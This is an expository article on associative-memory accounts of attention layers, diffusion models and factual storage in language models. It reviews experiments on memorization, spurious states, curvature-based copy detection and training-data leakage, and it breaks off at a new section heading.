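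Xu and colleagues trained language models with up to a few hundred million parameters and compared them with standard models of the same dimensions. Their attention layers had about half the usual number of parameters, yet text prediction was almost as good. The feed-forward layers, with two thirds of the usual number, did somewhat worse. Models built entirely from the new layers trained stably and came close to the standard models. These models included additions such as a diagonal term in the matrix that compares queries with keys, which was essential for good performance.

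Taking two steps per layer instead of one consistently improved results, and two-step attention could beat the standard version. Running an ordinary layer twice brought little or no benefit. Three or more steps gave no consistent further gain, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through many steps, though up to eight steps helped on a small artificial problem.

Even in these models, attention need not have attractors. The attention energy of Xu and colleagues omits the ½ s·s term found in the Hopfield version. The remaining energy is concave, so it has no minimum where a state could settle, and repeated steps would keep moving the state outward unless normalization or the feed-forward layers prevented it. The experiments show that language models can work well when each layer takes a step or two down an energy, but not that the state reaches a minimum or that standard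 models, whose matrices are all separate, follow an energy at all.

*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) starts from a more general Hopfield network, which reduces to ordinary attention when one group of variables adjusts instantly to the rest. Dropping that assumption gives a layer that passes information about attention scores to later layers. The change improved performance on several language and image tasks, which shows that the theory can suggest useful designs.

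Alswaidan and Varner ran the unchanged attention calculation in a loop, feeding each output back in with some random noise. They used 100 stored images of the digit 3. At β = 2,000, a single run stayed in the basin where it started. At β = 200, runs crossed between basins and produced images that differed more from the stored ones. This system has basins that one can test by disturbing the state, but its repeated updates come from the loop, which an attention head in a standard transformer does not have.

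## Image diffusion models between memorization and generalization

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a neural network learns to estimate clean images from copies corrupted with Gaussian noise of varying strength. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, works this way. Because a diffusion model repeats its update many times, unlike an attention head, one can study which images it settles on.

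### Training images as stored patterns

Suppose the training set contains K images ξ¹, …, ξᴷ, each a list of pixel values. Gaussian noise of variance v turns each image into a cloud of possible noisy versions, so the probability of a noisy image x is proportional to

Σ_μ exp(−|x − ξ^μ|²/2v).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2v gives an energy that is low where noisy images are likely:

E(x) = −2v ln Σ_μ exp(−|x − ξ^μ|²/2v).

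This is the energy of a dense associative memory whose stored patterns are the training images. The noise variance acts as the temperature. As the noise decreases, one broad energy valley splits into a separate valley for each image. *In Search of Dispersed Memories* presents diffusion models as associative memory networks, and *The Statistical Thermodynamics of Generative Diffusion Models* shows that the energy behind attention is equivalent to the free energy of a diffusion model trained on a finite set of points.

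The network learns the score, the direction in which the probability rises fastest. For the density above, the score points from the noisy image toward a softmax-weighted average of the training images. A single attention layer denoised vectors with the same kind of average, but its clean examples were in the prompt, whereas whatever a diffusion model retains of the training images has to be in its weights.

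The energy changes at each step of generation because the noise decreases. Two images, like two attention keys of equal length, share a valley until the standard deviation of the noise drops below half the distance between them. By the last step, every training image has its own valley unless it is nearly identical to another. A network that learned this energy exactly would therefore generate only copies of its training images, as Pham points out.

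In a 2024 workshop paper, Pham and colleagues compared diffusion models to overloaded associative memories. A network of limited size cannot keep a separate valley for every image once the training set is large enough, and they proposed that the spurious states that then appear mark the onset of generalization. They predicted that as the training set grows, a model would first reproduce training images, then generate some new images repeatedly, and finally produce images that hardly ever repeat. Researchers already knew that larger training sets reduce copying, so the new part of the prediction was the middle stage.

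### Points on a circle

Pham and colleagues illustrate the three stages with "images" that have only two coordinates and lie on a circle of radius 1. With infinitely many training points, the energy has an exact formula,

E = R² + 1 − (1/β) ln I₀(2βR), where β = 1/(2v).

R is the distance from the center, and I₀ is a modified Bessel function that comes from averaging over the circle. The energy does not depend on the angle, so every point on the circle has the same energy. If the noise variance is above 1/2, the energy is lowest at the center. As the noise falls, the minimum moves outward and the energy approaches (R − 1)², a circular trench with a flat floor. At a variance of 0.025, the minimum is at a radius of 0.987.

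They trained separate networks on different numbers of points. With two points, the energy minima were at the training points, and the network reproduced them. With nine, some generated points clustered where there was no training point, and the energy there was lower than at nearby training points. With 1,000, the generated points spread around the whole circle, and the learned energy closely matched the formula.

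The exact energy cannot easily account for the new minima at nine training points. Generation continued until the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.003, at which level two training points share a minimum only if they are within about 0.006 of each other. Nine random points on a circle rarely include such a close pair. The network must therefore have smoothed the energy, so the formula explains why a diffusion model resembles an associative memory but does not by itself predict when spurious states will appear.

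### Counting duplicates

The main experiment used four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), and LSUN-Church (churches, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels). For each dataset, Pham and colleagues trained 38 models on training sets that ranged from two images to the whole dataset. They then generated four times as many images from each model as it had trained on. They counted a generated image as spurious if it had a near-copy among the other generated images but none in the training set.

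To identify near-copies, the researchers measured the distance from each generated image to the closest training image and to the closest other generated image. They compared pixels directly for digits and clothing, and used a measure based on a neural network's features for photographs. Each set of distances usually formed two groups, near-copies and the rest, and the researchers chose a threshold between them by eye for each training-set size. They also inspected borderline images. In Fashion-MNIST, the distances between generated images did not always form two clear groups.

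In all four collections, the share of memorized images fell as the training set grew, the share of generalized images rose, and spurious images peaked in between:

| Collection | Images available | Training-set size at the spurious peak |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Church | 126,227 | 4,896 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,862 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 7,724 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | slightly below 21,379 |

At its peak, the share of spurious images is small, at about 4% of the images generated for CIFAR-10. This percentage depends partly on how many images are generated. It rose to about 6% when the researchers generated eight times as many images as the training set contained, rather than four times as many, presumably because a rarely visited attractor is more likely to turn up twice in a larger sample.

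One spurious image from the model trained on Fashion-MNIST is a shirt with a single sleeve. The model produced it more than once, although it is not in the training set. The training set contains many shirts with two sleeves and many with none, and the image looks like a combination of the two. Pham and colleagues do not claim that spurious states in diffusion models are mixtures, because the way they are built from the training data depends on the network. Pham considers "patch mixing" a good explanation for their content. In this mechanism, which Kamb and Ganguli proposed in 2025, a model composes new images from local pieces of different training images. This would explain the missing sleeve, but it does not obviously explain why the model makes the same combination repeatedly.

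Chance resemblance between generated images does not explain the peak in spurious images. It becomes more likely as the sample grows, but spurious images became rarer at the largest training sets, which also had the largest generated sets. Imperfect copies are harder to rule out. An attractor might drift away from a training image as the model nears its capacity, just as a Hopfield network near its capacity settles on patterns with a few wrong neurons. The test would count the attractor as spurious once it had drifted past the threshold. The one-sleeved shirt is not a case of this kind, but the exact percentages depend on the threshold the researchers chose.

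Larger networks reached the peak at larger training sets, as one would expect if the peak marks the limit of what a model can memorize:

| Collection | Network parameters | Training-set size at the spurious peak |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 million | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 million | 5,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 27.4 million | 4,862 |
| LSUN-Church | 109.7 million | 6,086 |

Quadrupling the number of parameters multiplied the training-set size at which the peak occurred by 2.3 for CIFAR-10 but only by 1.25 for LSUN-Church. These results have no counterpart to the classical limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron. The theory correctly predicted the order of the stages and the direction network size would shift them, but it did not predict the peak's location or height.

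These models use little attention. The image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which combine neighboring pixels, with an attention block at one intermediate resolution. The circle network has no attention and still formed spurious states. The experiments are therefore evidence about networks trained to remove noise, whatever their design, rather than about transformers specifically.

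### Basins and curvature

Repeated output suggests that an image has a basin of attraction, but a more direct test is to disturb the image and see whether the model restores it. Generation runs through a fixed schedule of noise levels instead of continuing until nothing changes, so an image counts as restored if the model ends at it when the schedule finishes. Pham and colleagues added noise to an image 20 times at a given level, let the model remove it, and counted how often the result was close to the original. They raised the noise until recovery succeeded in fewer than 80% of trials. They took the distance between the image and its most damaged recoverable version as the basin's radius and calculated the volume of a ball with that radius.

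Memorized images had the largest basins at first, but these shrank to about the size of the spurious images' basins as the training set grew. Memorized and spurious images both had larger basins than generalized images. This is good evidence that spurious images are attractors, but comparing volumes exaggerates the differences. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a ball with a radius only 1% larger has nearly 20 trillion times the volume. The basins also may not be shaped like balls.

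The second measurement was curvature, or how steeply the energy rises around an image. If the image sits in a narrow pit, the energy rises steeply in every direction, but if it sits on a flat valley floor, the energy barely changes in some directions. To estimate the curvature, the researchers added slight noise to an image many times, recorded the network's score at each noisy version, and calculated the singular values of the resulting matrix, where small values correspond to flat directions.

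Memorized and spurious images generally had fewer flat directions than generalized ones. In MNIST and LSUN-Church, the curves for the three kinds were clearly separate at many training-set sizes, especially at or after the spurious peak. But in CIFAR-10 the curves overlapped heavily throughout the transition, so curvature could not identify spurious images at the sizes where they were most common. Around the training images, curvature fell consistently as the training set grew, which fits with separate pits merging into a smoother surface.

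The researchers also compared energies by adding up the score along a path between each image and a reference image. During the transition in CIFAR-10, spurious images had the lowest energy of the three kinds. In this respect they are more like prototypes, which can have lower energy than the stored examples they represent, than like three-pattern mixtures, which have higher energy than the stored patterns. The comparison is only approximate because, as Pham notes, a score network need not follow the slope of any single energy function, and without one the result can depend on the path. Four different reference images gave slightly different values but the same general trend.

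### Capacity or training time

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain the transition by the length of training. They find that the time at which a model starts to generate good images does not depend on the size of the training set, while the later time at which it starts to memorize grows in proportion to the number of training images. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which the model generalizes before it starts to memorize. The model avoids memorization however long training continues only if the training set exceeds a certain size, which depends on the model.

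The duplicate experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from one based on capacity, because all models for a given collection trained for the same number of steps. For CIFAR-10, 500,000 steps with 128 images each amount to about 10,900 passes through a training set of 5,862 images, but only 1,280 passes through the full 50,000. Models with large training sets may have generalized because training stopped before they began to memorize. The effect of network size does not distinguish the two explanations either. Pham cites work by Favero and colleagues (2026) that suggests larger networks may have a shorter period of generalization. This would also shift the transition to larger training sets.

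Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, provide further evidence that training time matters. They trained one model on 10,240 photographs of faces. It generalized at first and began copying only after about 100,000 steps. In a second experiment, they trained models on sets of 128 to 4,096 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every model except the one trained on 4,096 pictures eventually produced only copies.

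Pham regards the two explanations as complementary and leaves the effect of training time on spurious states to future work. Bonnaire and colleagues' account also includes a capacity limit, but its two time scales do not by themselves imply a stage at which the model repeats images it has never seen. One could test for such a stage by keeping the training set fixed and counting duplicates as training proceeds. If spurious images peaked just before copying began, that would support the associative memory account in a way the present experiments cannot. Pham also describes the claim that spurious states cause generalization as a plausible interpretation of the results, which do not prove it.

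### Candidates from Stable Diffusion

Repeating the duplicate test on Stable Diffusion would require training many large models and generating more images than their enormous training sets contain. Pham and colleagues instead chose a few prompts by hand, generated images with version 1.4 of the model, and measured the curvature around each image. The images with the highest curvature were exact copies of training images. Those with intermediate curvature, the candidates for spurious states, resembled a training image but differed in, for example, the color and pattern of a rug or the color of a curtain. Those with low curvature varied more and differed more from the training image. Four different random starts with the same prompt gave similar results for the first two kinds.

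This evidence is much weaker than the duplicate counts. The researchers selected the examples, tested only a small number, and did not search the training set for copies of the candidates. A fixed prompt also limits what the model can generate, so outputs from four starts could be similar even if no basin would exist without the prompt. Pham and colleagues suggest that prompts explain why all the images from Stable Diffusion, including the generalized ones, had fairly high curvature.

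The candidates may also be partial copies. Their prompts came from published lists of prompts the model was already suspected of having memorized. Ryan Webster, who compiled one of the lists, had identified "template verbatims", images that reproduce a fixed part of a training image while other details vary. A room that stays the same while the pattern of its rug changes fits that description well. Such an image would be a partly successful retrieval of stored data rather than a new attractor.

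### Curvature as a detector of copied images

Other groups have also used curvature to find memorized images, without relying on associative memory theory. If a model has memorized an image, its output for the corresponding prompt hardly varies, and for a Gaussian distribution low variance means high curvature. But outputs can also vary little because of what they depict. When a prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels must be nearly constant, whether or not the model has copied anything.

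Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, correct for this by subtracting the curvature of a model that fits the data less closely. This can be the same model without the prompt, or an earlier version with less training. They tested the method on prompts known to produce copies (500 for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion and 219 for version 2.1) and on ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of memorized prompts that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones:

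| Measure | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 8.2% | 0% |
| Curvature minus that of the model without a prompt | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| Curvature minus that of a less-trained version | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| Squared difference between the scores with and without a prompt | 98.2% | 96.8% |

The last measure approximates the curvature difference but takes less computation, because it needs no second derivatives. Curvature alone is close to useless for detecting memorization at this error rate, although it contains some information. This is another reason to be cautious about the Stable Diffusion candidates, which Pham and colleagues ranked by curvature without such a correction. Kim and Lee's method can also show which part of an image the model has copied, so it could help decide whether the candidates are partial copies.

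How well curvature reveals memorization depends on the noise level. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, found that at high noise the curvature is about the same in all directions, so a single number for its overall strength works well. At low noise, some directions are much steeper than others, and that number no longer separates copied images well from the rest. A better signal at low noise is how closely the direction in which the prompt pushes the image agrees with the direction in which the model would move without a prompt. The agreement is closer for memorized prompts. A detector that combines both signals was at least about five times faster than the previous best method, since it can assess a prompt from pure noise, before the model has generated any of the image.

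Curvature can also serve as a warning during training. Sule and colleagues tracked a related quantity, the curvature of the training loss around each image. Its average over the training images rose along with copying but had begun to rise earlier, so it did not show when copying began. The gap between this average and the one for held-out images was a clearer sign, and it opened as copying accelerated. The ordinary loss on held-out images kept falling, so it did not indicate copying. In the ImageNet experiment, however, the gap peaked when most models were already copying, so a developer would have to use judgment to choose a smaller gap at which to stop training. The curvature around an individual image did not predict how often the model would copy it.

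Pham suggests a different warning, based on spurious states. A developer could monitor how common they are, perhaps through their curvature, and stop training or add data when they become abundant, without searching the training set. But no experiment has yet shown that, within a single training run, spurious states become common before copying begins, and the overlapping CIFAR-10 curves suggest that curvature alone would often miss them. The other groups' detectors cannot identify spurious states either, because they sort images only into copied and not copied. Memorized and spurious images both recur and have high curvature, so the only demonstrated way to tell them apart is to compare them with the training images.

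## A text diffusion transformer that recovers sentences it never saw

Words are discrete, so diffusion models for text can't add a little noise to each one as image models do to pixels. They instead corrupt a passage by changing some of its tokens, and learn to undo the changes. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) treats one such model as an associative memory. The model is a transformer that applies its update many times and can revise any word at any step, so one can give it a slightly altered sentence and see whether it recovers the original.

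### Restoring randomly replaced tokens

In uniform-state diffusion, each token of a training passage survives to time t with probability αₜ; otherwise, a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary replaces it. αₜ falls from about 1 at t = 0 to about 0 at t = 1. With the common choice αₜ = 1 − t, the process has redrawn about a fifth of the tokens by t = 0.2.

The transformer reads the whole corrupted passage and outputs, for every position, a probability for each possible original token. To generate text, the model starts from random tokens and moves in small steps from t = 1 to t = 0. *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact formula for a step. If the model is certain which token belongs at a position and the current token is a different one, a step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 corrects it with 20% probability, keeps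 it with 67% probability, and otherwise draws another random token. If the current token already matches the prediction, it almost certainly stays. When the model is uncertain, the formula uses its predicted probabilities instead of a single certain token.

Most text diffusion models instead use masking, which replaces tokens with blanks for the model to fill in. The standard procedure never changes a word after the model has filled it in. Such a model cannot correct a wrong word that is already visible, so uniform-state diffusion is better for testing whether a sentence has a basin.

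### How prediction can create basins without an energy function

The argument that such a transformer could have basins comes from a much simpler network. In D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings*, each neuron takes the sign of its total input, as in the original Hopfield network, but the connection Wᵢⱼ need not equal Wⱼᵢ. The stability margin of neuron i in a stored pattern ξ is then

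Δᵢ = ξᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ξⱼ.

Positive margins make the pattern a fixed point, but a fixed point can lack a basin. For example, if every neuron copied its own value, all states would be fixed and none would attract its neighbors. To get a basin, one requires Δᵢ > k for every neuron, where k is a positive minimum margin. The squared weights into each neuron must sum to a fixed total, here 1, because otherwise scaling up all the weights would increase the margin.

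With 0.4 random patterns per neuron, the largest possible margin is about 1.24. For a neuron with this minimum margin, flipping 10% of the neurons at random lowers the average push toward the correct value from 1.24 to 0.99 and adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.6. After one update, such a neuron has about a 5% chance of being wrong, so the update roughly halves the number of errors. This chance is the same whether or not the neuron was flipped, because neurons receive no input from themselves.

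Training can produce these margins by making each neuron predictable from the others. If M is the margin computed with the unscaled weights, the network gives a neuron its correct value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2M)). Multiplying these probabilities over all neurons and patterns gives the pseudo-likelihood, which training maximizes. Each training step changes Wᵢⱼ in proportion to

Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ [1 − tanh(Mᵢ^μ)].

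The product ξᵢξⱼ is Hebb's rule. Pham and colleagues call the factor in brackets a penalty. It is 1 when M = 0, 0.24 when M = 1 and 0.005 when M = 3, and it approaches 2 for a neuron that is badly wrong. If the weights start at zero, the first step is therefore exactly Hebb's rule. Later steps concentrate on the neurons with the smallest margins, and the weights slowly approach values that make the minimum margin as large as possible.

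The penalty also makes the weights asymmetric. Hebb's product is the same in both directions, but the change in Wᵢⱼ depends on the margin of neuron i, while the change in Wⱼᵢ depends on the margin of neuron j. Without symmetry, no energy function guarantees that the network settles, so D'Amico and colleagues tested this in simulations. Networks of 1,000 neurons had large basins at a load of 0.4, nearly three times the limit of the original Hopfield network. The basins shrank rapidly toward zero above a load of 1. Networks with symmetric weights had basins of the same size or smaller.

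Pham and colleagues repeated the test with 250 neurons and compared the basins with a simple formula, in which a margin of k lets the network tolerate flips in a fraction k²/4 of its neurons. The measured basins were larger than the formula predicted for the margins reached in training. However, the formula fails for large margins. At a load of 0.1, the largest possible margin is about 3, for which the formula would allow more flips than there are neurons. It ignores how the flips themselves weaken the signal. A wider margin does make a pattern more robust, but the formula doesn't reliably measure how much.

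D'Amico and colleagues also trained their networks on related examples. A network trained on enough small pictures of handwritten digits settled at an overlap of about 0.85 with the starting picture, whether or not that picture was in the training set. When the training data were protein sequences, the final state matched the starting sequence at only 55–60% of positions. That is more than two natural sequences from the same family usually share, but well short of retrieval. An unseen example can therefore have an attractor near it without being an attractor itself.

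### Recovering training text and unseen text

Pham and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes, with about 24, 135 and 384 million parameters, on 128-token passages from LM1B, a standard dataset for testing language models. They trained 54 models of each size, on fractions of the dataset ranging from 0.01% to 100%.

In the first experiment, the researchers corrupted passages to varying degrees and had the model pick the most probable token at every step. A small model trained on little data changed every token of an unseen passage, even the ones left uncorrupted. A model of the same size trained on the full collection kept most of the unseen passage. As the training set grew, the models got worse at recovering training passages and better at recovering unseen ones.

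The second experiment used the model's ordinary random sampling and measured the token recovery rate, which is the share of corrupted tokens that return to their original values. Pham and colleagues tested each model on 5,000 training passages and 5,000 unseen ones, at several noise levels. With very little training data, the models restored training passages perfectly but did badly on unseen ones. With more data, the two recovery rates converged to the same value. As with the image models, larger models needed more data before recovery of their training passages began to fall.

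One training passage shows the effect of this change. At a noise level of 0.5, a 384-million-parameter model trained on about 0.07% of the collection restored the passage exactly. The same kind of model trained on the full collection restored some of the words and replaced others, producing a new sentence.

Pham and colleagues looked for this transition because simpler associative memories had shown it, so the theory suggested the result in advance. But the ordinary account of overfitting also predicts it. A model trained on few examples memorizes them and does badly on anything else, while a model trained on many does about equally well on training examples and new ones. The convergence of the two curves therefore fits the associative memory account but doesn't favor it over the ordinary one.

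Like the image experiments, this experiment leaves open the role of training time. All the models trained for up to a million steps, so a model with 0.01% of the collection could train on each passage 10,000 times as often as a model with all of it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows that training time matters in a masked diffusion model trained on Wikipedia text. At first, the model improved on both training and unseen text. Later it began to copy its training text, and its loss on unseen text suddenly rose.

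### Whether the unseen sentences have basins

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a high recovery rate does not prove that an unseen sentence has a basin, because the model may simply have predicted the missing words correctly. Any competent language model can complete "the President of the United", whether or not the whole sentence is stable.

The recovery rate is also an average over tokens. If the noise changes 26 of the 128 tokens and the model has an independent 80% chance of recovering each one, it recovers the whole passage only about 0.3% of the time.

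Pham and colleagues still use the term "basin" because the model ends near the original sentence instead of at an unrelated one, and its word changes usually leave the sentence valid. They propose that the attractor is flat, like a valley floor on which every point is an acceptable wording. This would explain why an intact unseen passage stayed unchanged under deterministic updates, while even slight corruption prevented full recovery. The corruption could have moved the text to another point on the same floor.

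But a passage can stay unchanged because the model copies it. The transformer can do this because it reads the current token at each position it predicts, whereas no neuron in the linear network receives input from itself. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, since models trained on little data did change intact passages. Still, it makes the stability of intact text weak evidence for a basin. The claim that the attractor is flat is also hard to refute as long as any sensible rewording counts as staying inside it. A better test would be to corrupt one sentence in many ways and check whether the results agree in meaning. Pham and colleagues leave measuring equivalent meaning to future work.

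The margin argument directly covers only one term of the diffusion model's training objective. Pham and colleagues suspect that the other terms enlarge the basins further, but Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They found that the standard objective for these models contains a term that pushes predictions toward equal probabilities for all tokens. With the common noise schedule, the effective target places on average only half of the probability on the correct token. They got a clearer training signal by removing the term, but did not measure the effect on basins.

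### Conditional entropy as a sign of memorization

The recovery rate requires the original text. Conditional entropy needs only the model and a passage, which can be one that the model has generated. For one position, it is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the model's probability for token k given the corrupted passage. H is 0 when the model is certain, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 10.8 when all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are. Adding up the values for all 128 positions gives the entropy of the passage.

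At the level of tokens, the ones that the model recovered had entropy near zero, while the ones it failed to recover had higher values. At the level of passages, Pham and colleagues compared training text with 100,000 passages that each model had generated from noise. They also measured how predictable the generated text was to an outside model, GPT-2 Large. This measure, perplexity, is low when the outside model gives the actual tokens high probability. The results changed together as the training set grew:

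| Training set | Recovery of corrupted tokens | Entropy of passages | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | Perfect for training text, poor for unseen text | Near zero for training text and much of the generated text | Low |
| Intermediate | Falling for training text, rising for unseen text | Different for training and generated text | Rises to a peak, then falls |
| Large | About the same for both | Similar for both, but above zero | Levels off |

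The entropies of training text and generated text match both when a model memorizes and when it generalizes, so one also has to check whether they are near zero, which is a sign of memorization. This sign is not reliable for single tokens, because some words are easy to predict in any text. Models trained on the full collection still had many tokens with almost no entropy. Pham and colleagues suggest that these are function words and set phrases, which act as "micro-attractors" inside new sentences, but they have not tested this.

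Pham and colleagues would also like to use entropy to measure how steep a basin is. For a continuous state near the bottom of an energy valley, the entropy is approximately a constant minus half the logarithm of the determinant of the curvature matrix. In one dimension, quadrupling the curvature halves the valley's width and lowers the entropy by ln 2. The derivation does not apply to tokens, which cannot change by small amounts. However, adding Gaussian noise to a vector that represents a token and then taking the largest entry reproduces uniform-state corruption. They suspect that this could extend the result to text, but they have not derived it.

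The peak in perplexity may be a sign of spurious states. It came at roughly the last training-set size at which the models still restored training passages perfectly, so the text they generated from noise was least natural while the training text was still stable. This would be expected if many runs missed the training passages and ended in spurious states, as random starts often do in a Hopfield network. But the models could equally have produced poor text because they had too little data to generalize. The duplicate test used for images would help distinguish these explanations, but the three experiments did not include it.

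### From recovery to finding unintended outputs

Starting near a known sentence shows how the model behaves around that sentence. It does not show how likely the model is to produce the sentence from noise or from a user's prompt, which is what matters for leaks of private data. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, measured this second quantity in masked diffusion models. They trained the models further on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, then gave them the 100 tokens before an email address and asked for the address. The table shows how many of 3,000 addresses each model would reproduce exactly with at least 50% probability in 10,000 attempts:

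| Model | All tokens in one step | One token per step |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | 0 | 16 |
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion parameters | does not apply | 213 |
| LLaDA, diffusion, 8 billion parameters | 9 | 179 |

The two smaller models had the same training data and computing budget, so the comparison suggests that masked diffusion leaks less. Using more steps increases leakage because each correctly restored token helps the model predict the rest. Luo and colleagues prove this for a fixed order of tokens, assuming that more correct context never makes recovery less likely. The 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model reconstructed Enron text more readily than emails from another collection. They take this as evidence of memorization, although the Enron text may also be easier to predict.

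Neither kind of test would discover a harmful output that nobody already suspected, because both begin with a reference text. The unseen LM1B sentences are ordinary ones that a model should handle well. Searching for unknown attractors would require starting from random states, counting duplicate outputs, and running disturbance tests like those for images.

One candidate for such a search comes from Wang and colleagues, who report that uniform-state models can collapse into repeating the same tokens on complex tasks. They attribute this to the model changing all positions at once without a signal for which tokens are already reliable. Their remedy gives each token its own noise level and has the model first fix in place the tokens it predicts with high confidence. They used it to build a 7-billion-parameter model that can handle mathematics and programming. Nobody has tested whether the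 repeated text is an attractor, and the associative memory account did not predict the repetition. The remedy also makes the system less like an associative memory, because the model treats each token as given once it is fixed.

Most text diffusion models still use masking, and uniform-state models are a minority. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that uniform-state models with 1.7 billion parameters did better on a test of school mathematics than masked and left-to-right models of the same size. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes left-to-right generation as the prevalent approach for language models in general.

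The margin argument does not apply to left-to-right models, which never revise a token. If the linear network predicted from left to right, each neuron would receive input only from the neurons before it. Nothing could correct an error in the first neuron, and the later neurons would adjust to it. A left-to-right language model may still return to a familiar topic or phrase later in the text, but the argument for basins around whole sentences does not imply that it will.

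## Facts and memorized text in language-model weights

A left-to-right language model can name the capital of France or recite a passage of its training data from its weights, without revising a word. The simplest theory of this storage also describes an associative memory, but one that retrieves its answer in a single step and has no attractors.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) illustrates the theory with countries and their capitals. Each country x has an input vector, or key, eₓ, and each capital has an output vector u. The outer product of two vectors is a table of all the products of their entries. To store the pairs, one adds up their outer products:

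W = Σₓ q(x) u_f(x) eₓᵀ,

where f(x) is the capital of country x and q(x) is the strength with which the matrix stores that pair. To look up a capital, one multiplies W by the country's key and picks the capital whose vector has the largest inner product, or score, with the result. Hebb's rule is the special case in which each pattern is its own answer.

*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) uses such matrices as a simplified model of a transformer's inner layers. Researchers have not settled which layers hold most of the facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes some studies that point to the feed-forward layers and others that point to attention.

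Suppose the matrix stores Niger with Niamey and Nigeria with Abuja, both at strength 1. All vectors have length 1, the capitals' vectors are at right angles, and the two keys have an inner product of 0.6. Looking up Niger gives

W e_Niger = u_Niamey + 0.6 u_Abuja.

If the keys were at right angles, Abuja would score 0. Here it scores 0.6 and Niamey scores 1, so the model gives the right capital. But if the training data mention Nigeria's capital more often, so that the matrix stores that pair at strength 2, Abuja scores 1.2 and the model gives the wrong capital.

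Cabannes and colleagues show that three stored pairs can produce an error even when their strengths are equal. For example, suppose Niger's key has an inner product of 0.6 with two other keys, and the capitals stored with those keys have an inner product of 0.8 with each other and 0 with Niamey. Each of those capitals then scores 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, which is higher than Niamey's score of 1.

The lookup can also return a city from neither pair. Suppose the Niger and Nigeria pairs are again stored at equal strength, and the vocabulary contains another city whose vector has an inner product of 0.7 with the vectors of both capitals. That city scores 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.12, more than Niamey. This is the closest that such a memory comes to a mixture state, but it is only a wrong answer to one query, and no other states converge to it.

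A Hopfield network would feed the result back in, and further updates could remove the weaker pattern. Here the matrix maps countries to capitals, so its output is not a valid input. The only correction comes from choosing the answer with the highest score. This removes the interference if the right answer still scores highest, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. The keys that lead to the same answer form a region of inputs, but every classifier has such regions, and they are not basins of attraction.

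### How many pairs fit

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a matrix with d rows and d columns can store a number of pairs proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors, if the vectors are random and every input has its own answer. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the exact limit for large d,

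p ln p = d²/2,

where p is the number of pairs. They derived it from a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing answers. Barnfield and colleagues then proved it for the original problem.

For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 pairs, compared with 138 patterns for a Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons. Nichani and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A Hopfield network has to reproduce the whole pattern, while here the right answer only has to outscore the others. Each item therefore contains about 15 bits instead of 1,000, so the advantage in bits stored per matrix entry is only about fivefold, roughly 0.7 against 0.14.

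Beyond the limit, no matrix can store all the pairs, and Giorlandino and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply in simulations. The measured transition approaches the formula's value slowly as d grows, and matrices of the sizes they tested stored more than the formula predicts. They also found that the best matrix raises each correct score just above the level the strongest competitor is likely to reach, unlike a plain sum of outer products. This suggests a memory near its limit answers correctly by narrow margins.

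The capacity can drop to about d if many inputs share the same answer, as in the model of Cabannes and colleagues. In that model, some facts are also much more common than others. The probability of the x-th most common input is proportional to x^(−α), a pattern known as Zipf's law. They proved that the error rate of a good storage scheme, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

d^(−(α−1)) + T^(−(1−1/α)),

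where T is the number of training examples. For α = 2, this is 1/d + 1/√T, so it takes twice the width or four times the data to halve the corresponding term. With unlimited data, the result depends on what the matrix stores:

| Pairs stored | Error for α = 2 |
|---|---|
| All, at equal strength | High until d exceeds the number of pairs |
| All, in proportion to their frequency | Falls as d^(−1/4) |
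| Only the most common, about d of them | Falls as 1/d |

Storing every fact equally leads to a general failure, which Cabannes and colleagues call overflow, like that of an overloaded Hopfield network. The other schemes keep the common facts and lose the rare ones. Training by incremental corrections can fail in either way. Large steps may erase earlier pairs, while small steps may never store the rare ones.

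### From one matrix to a transformer

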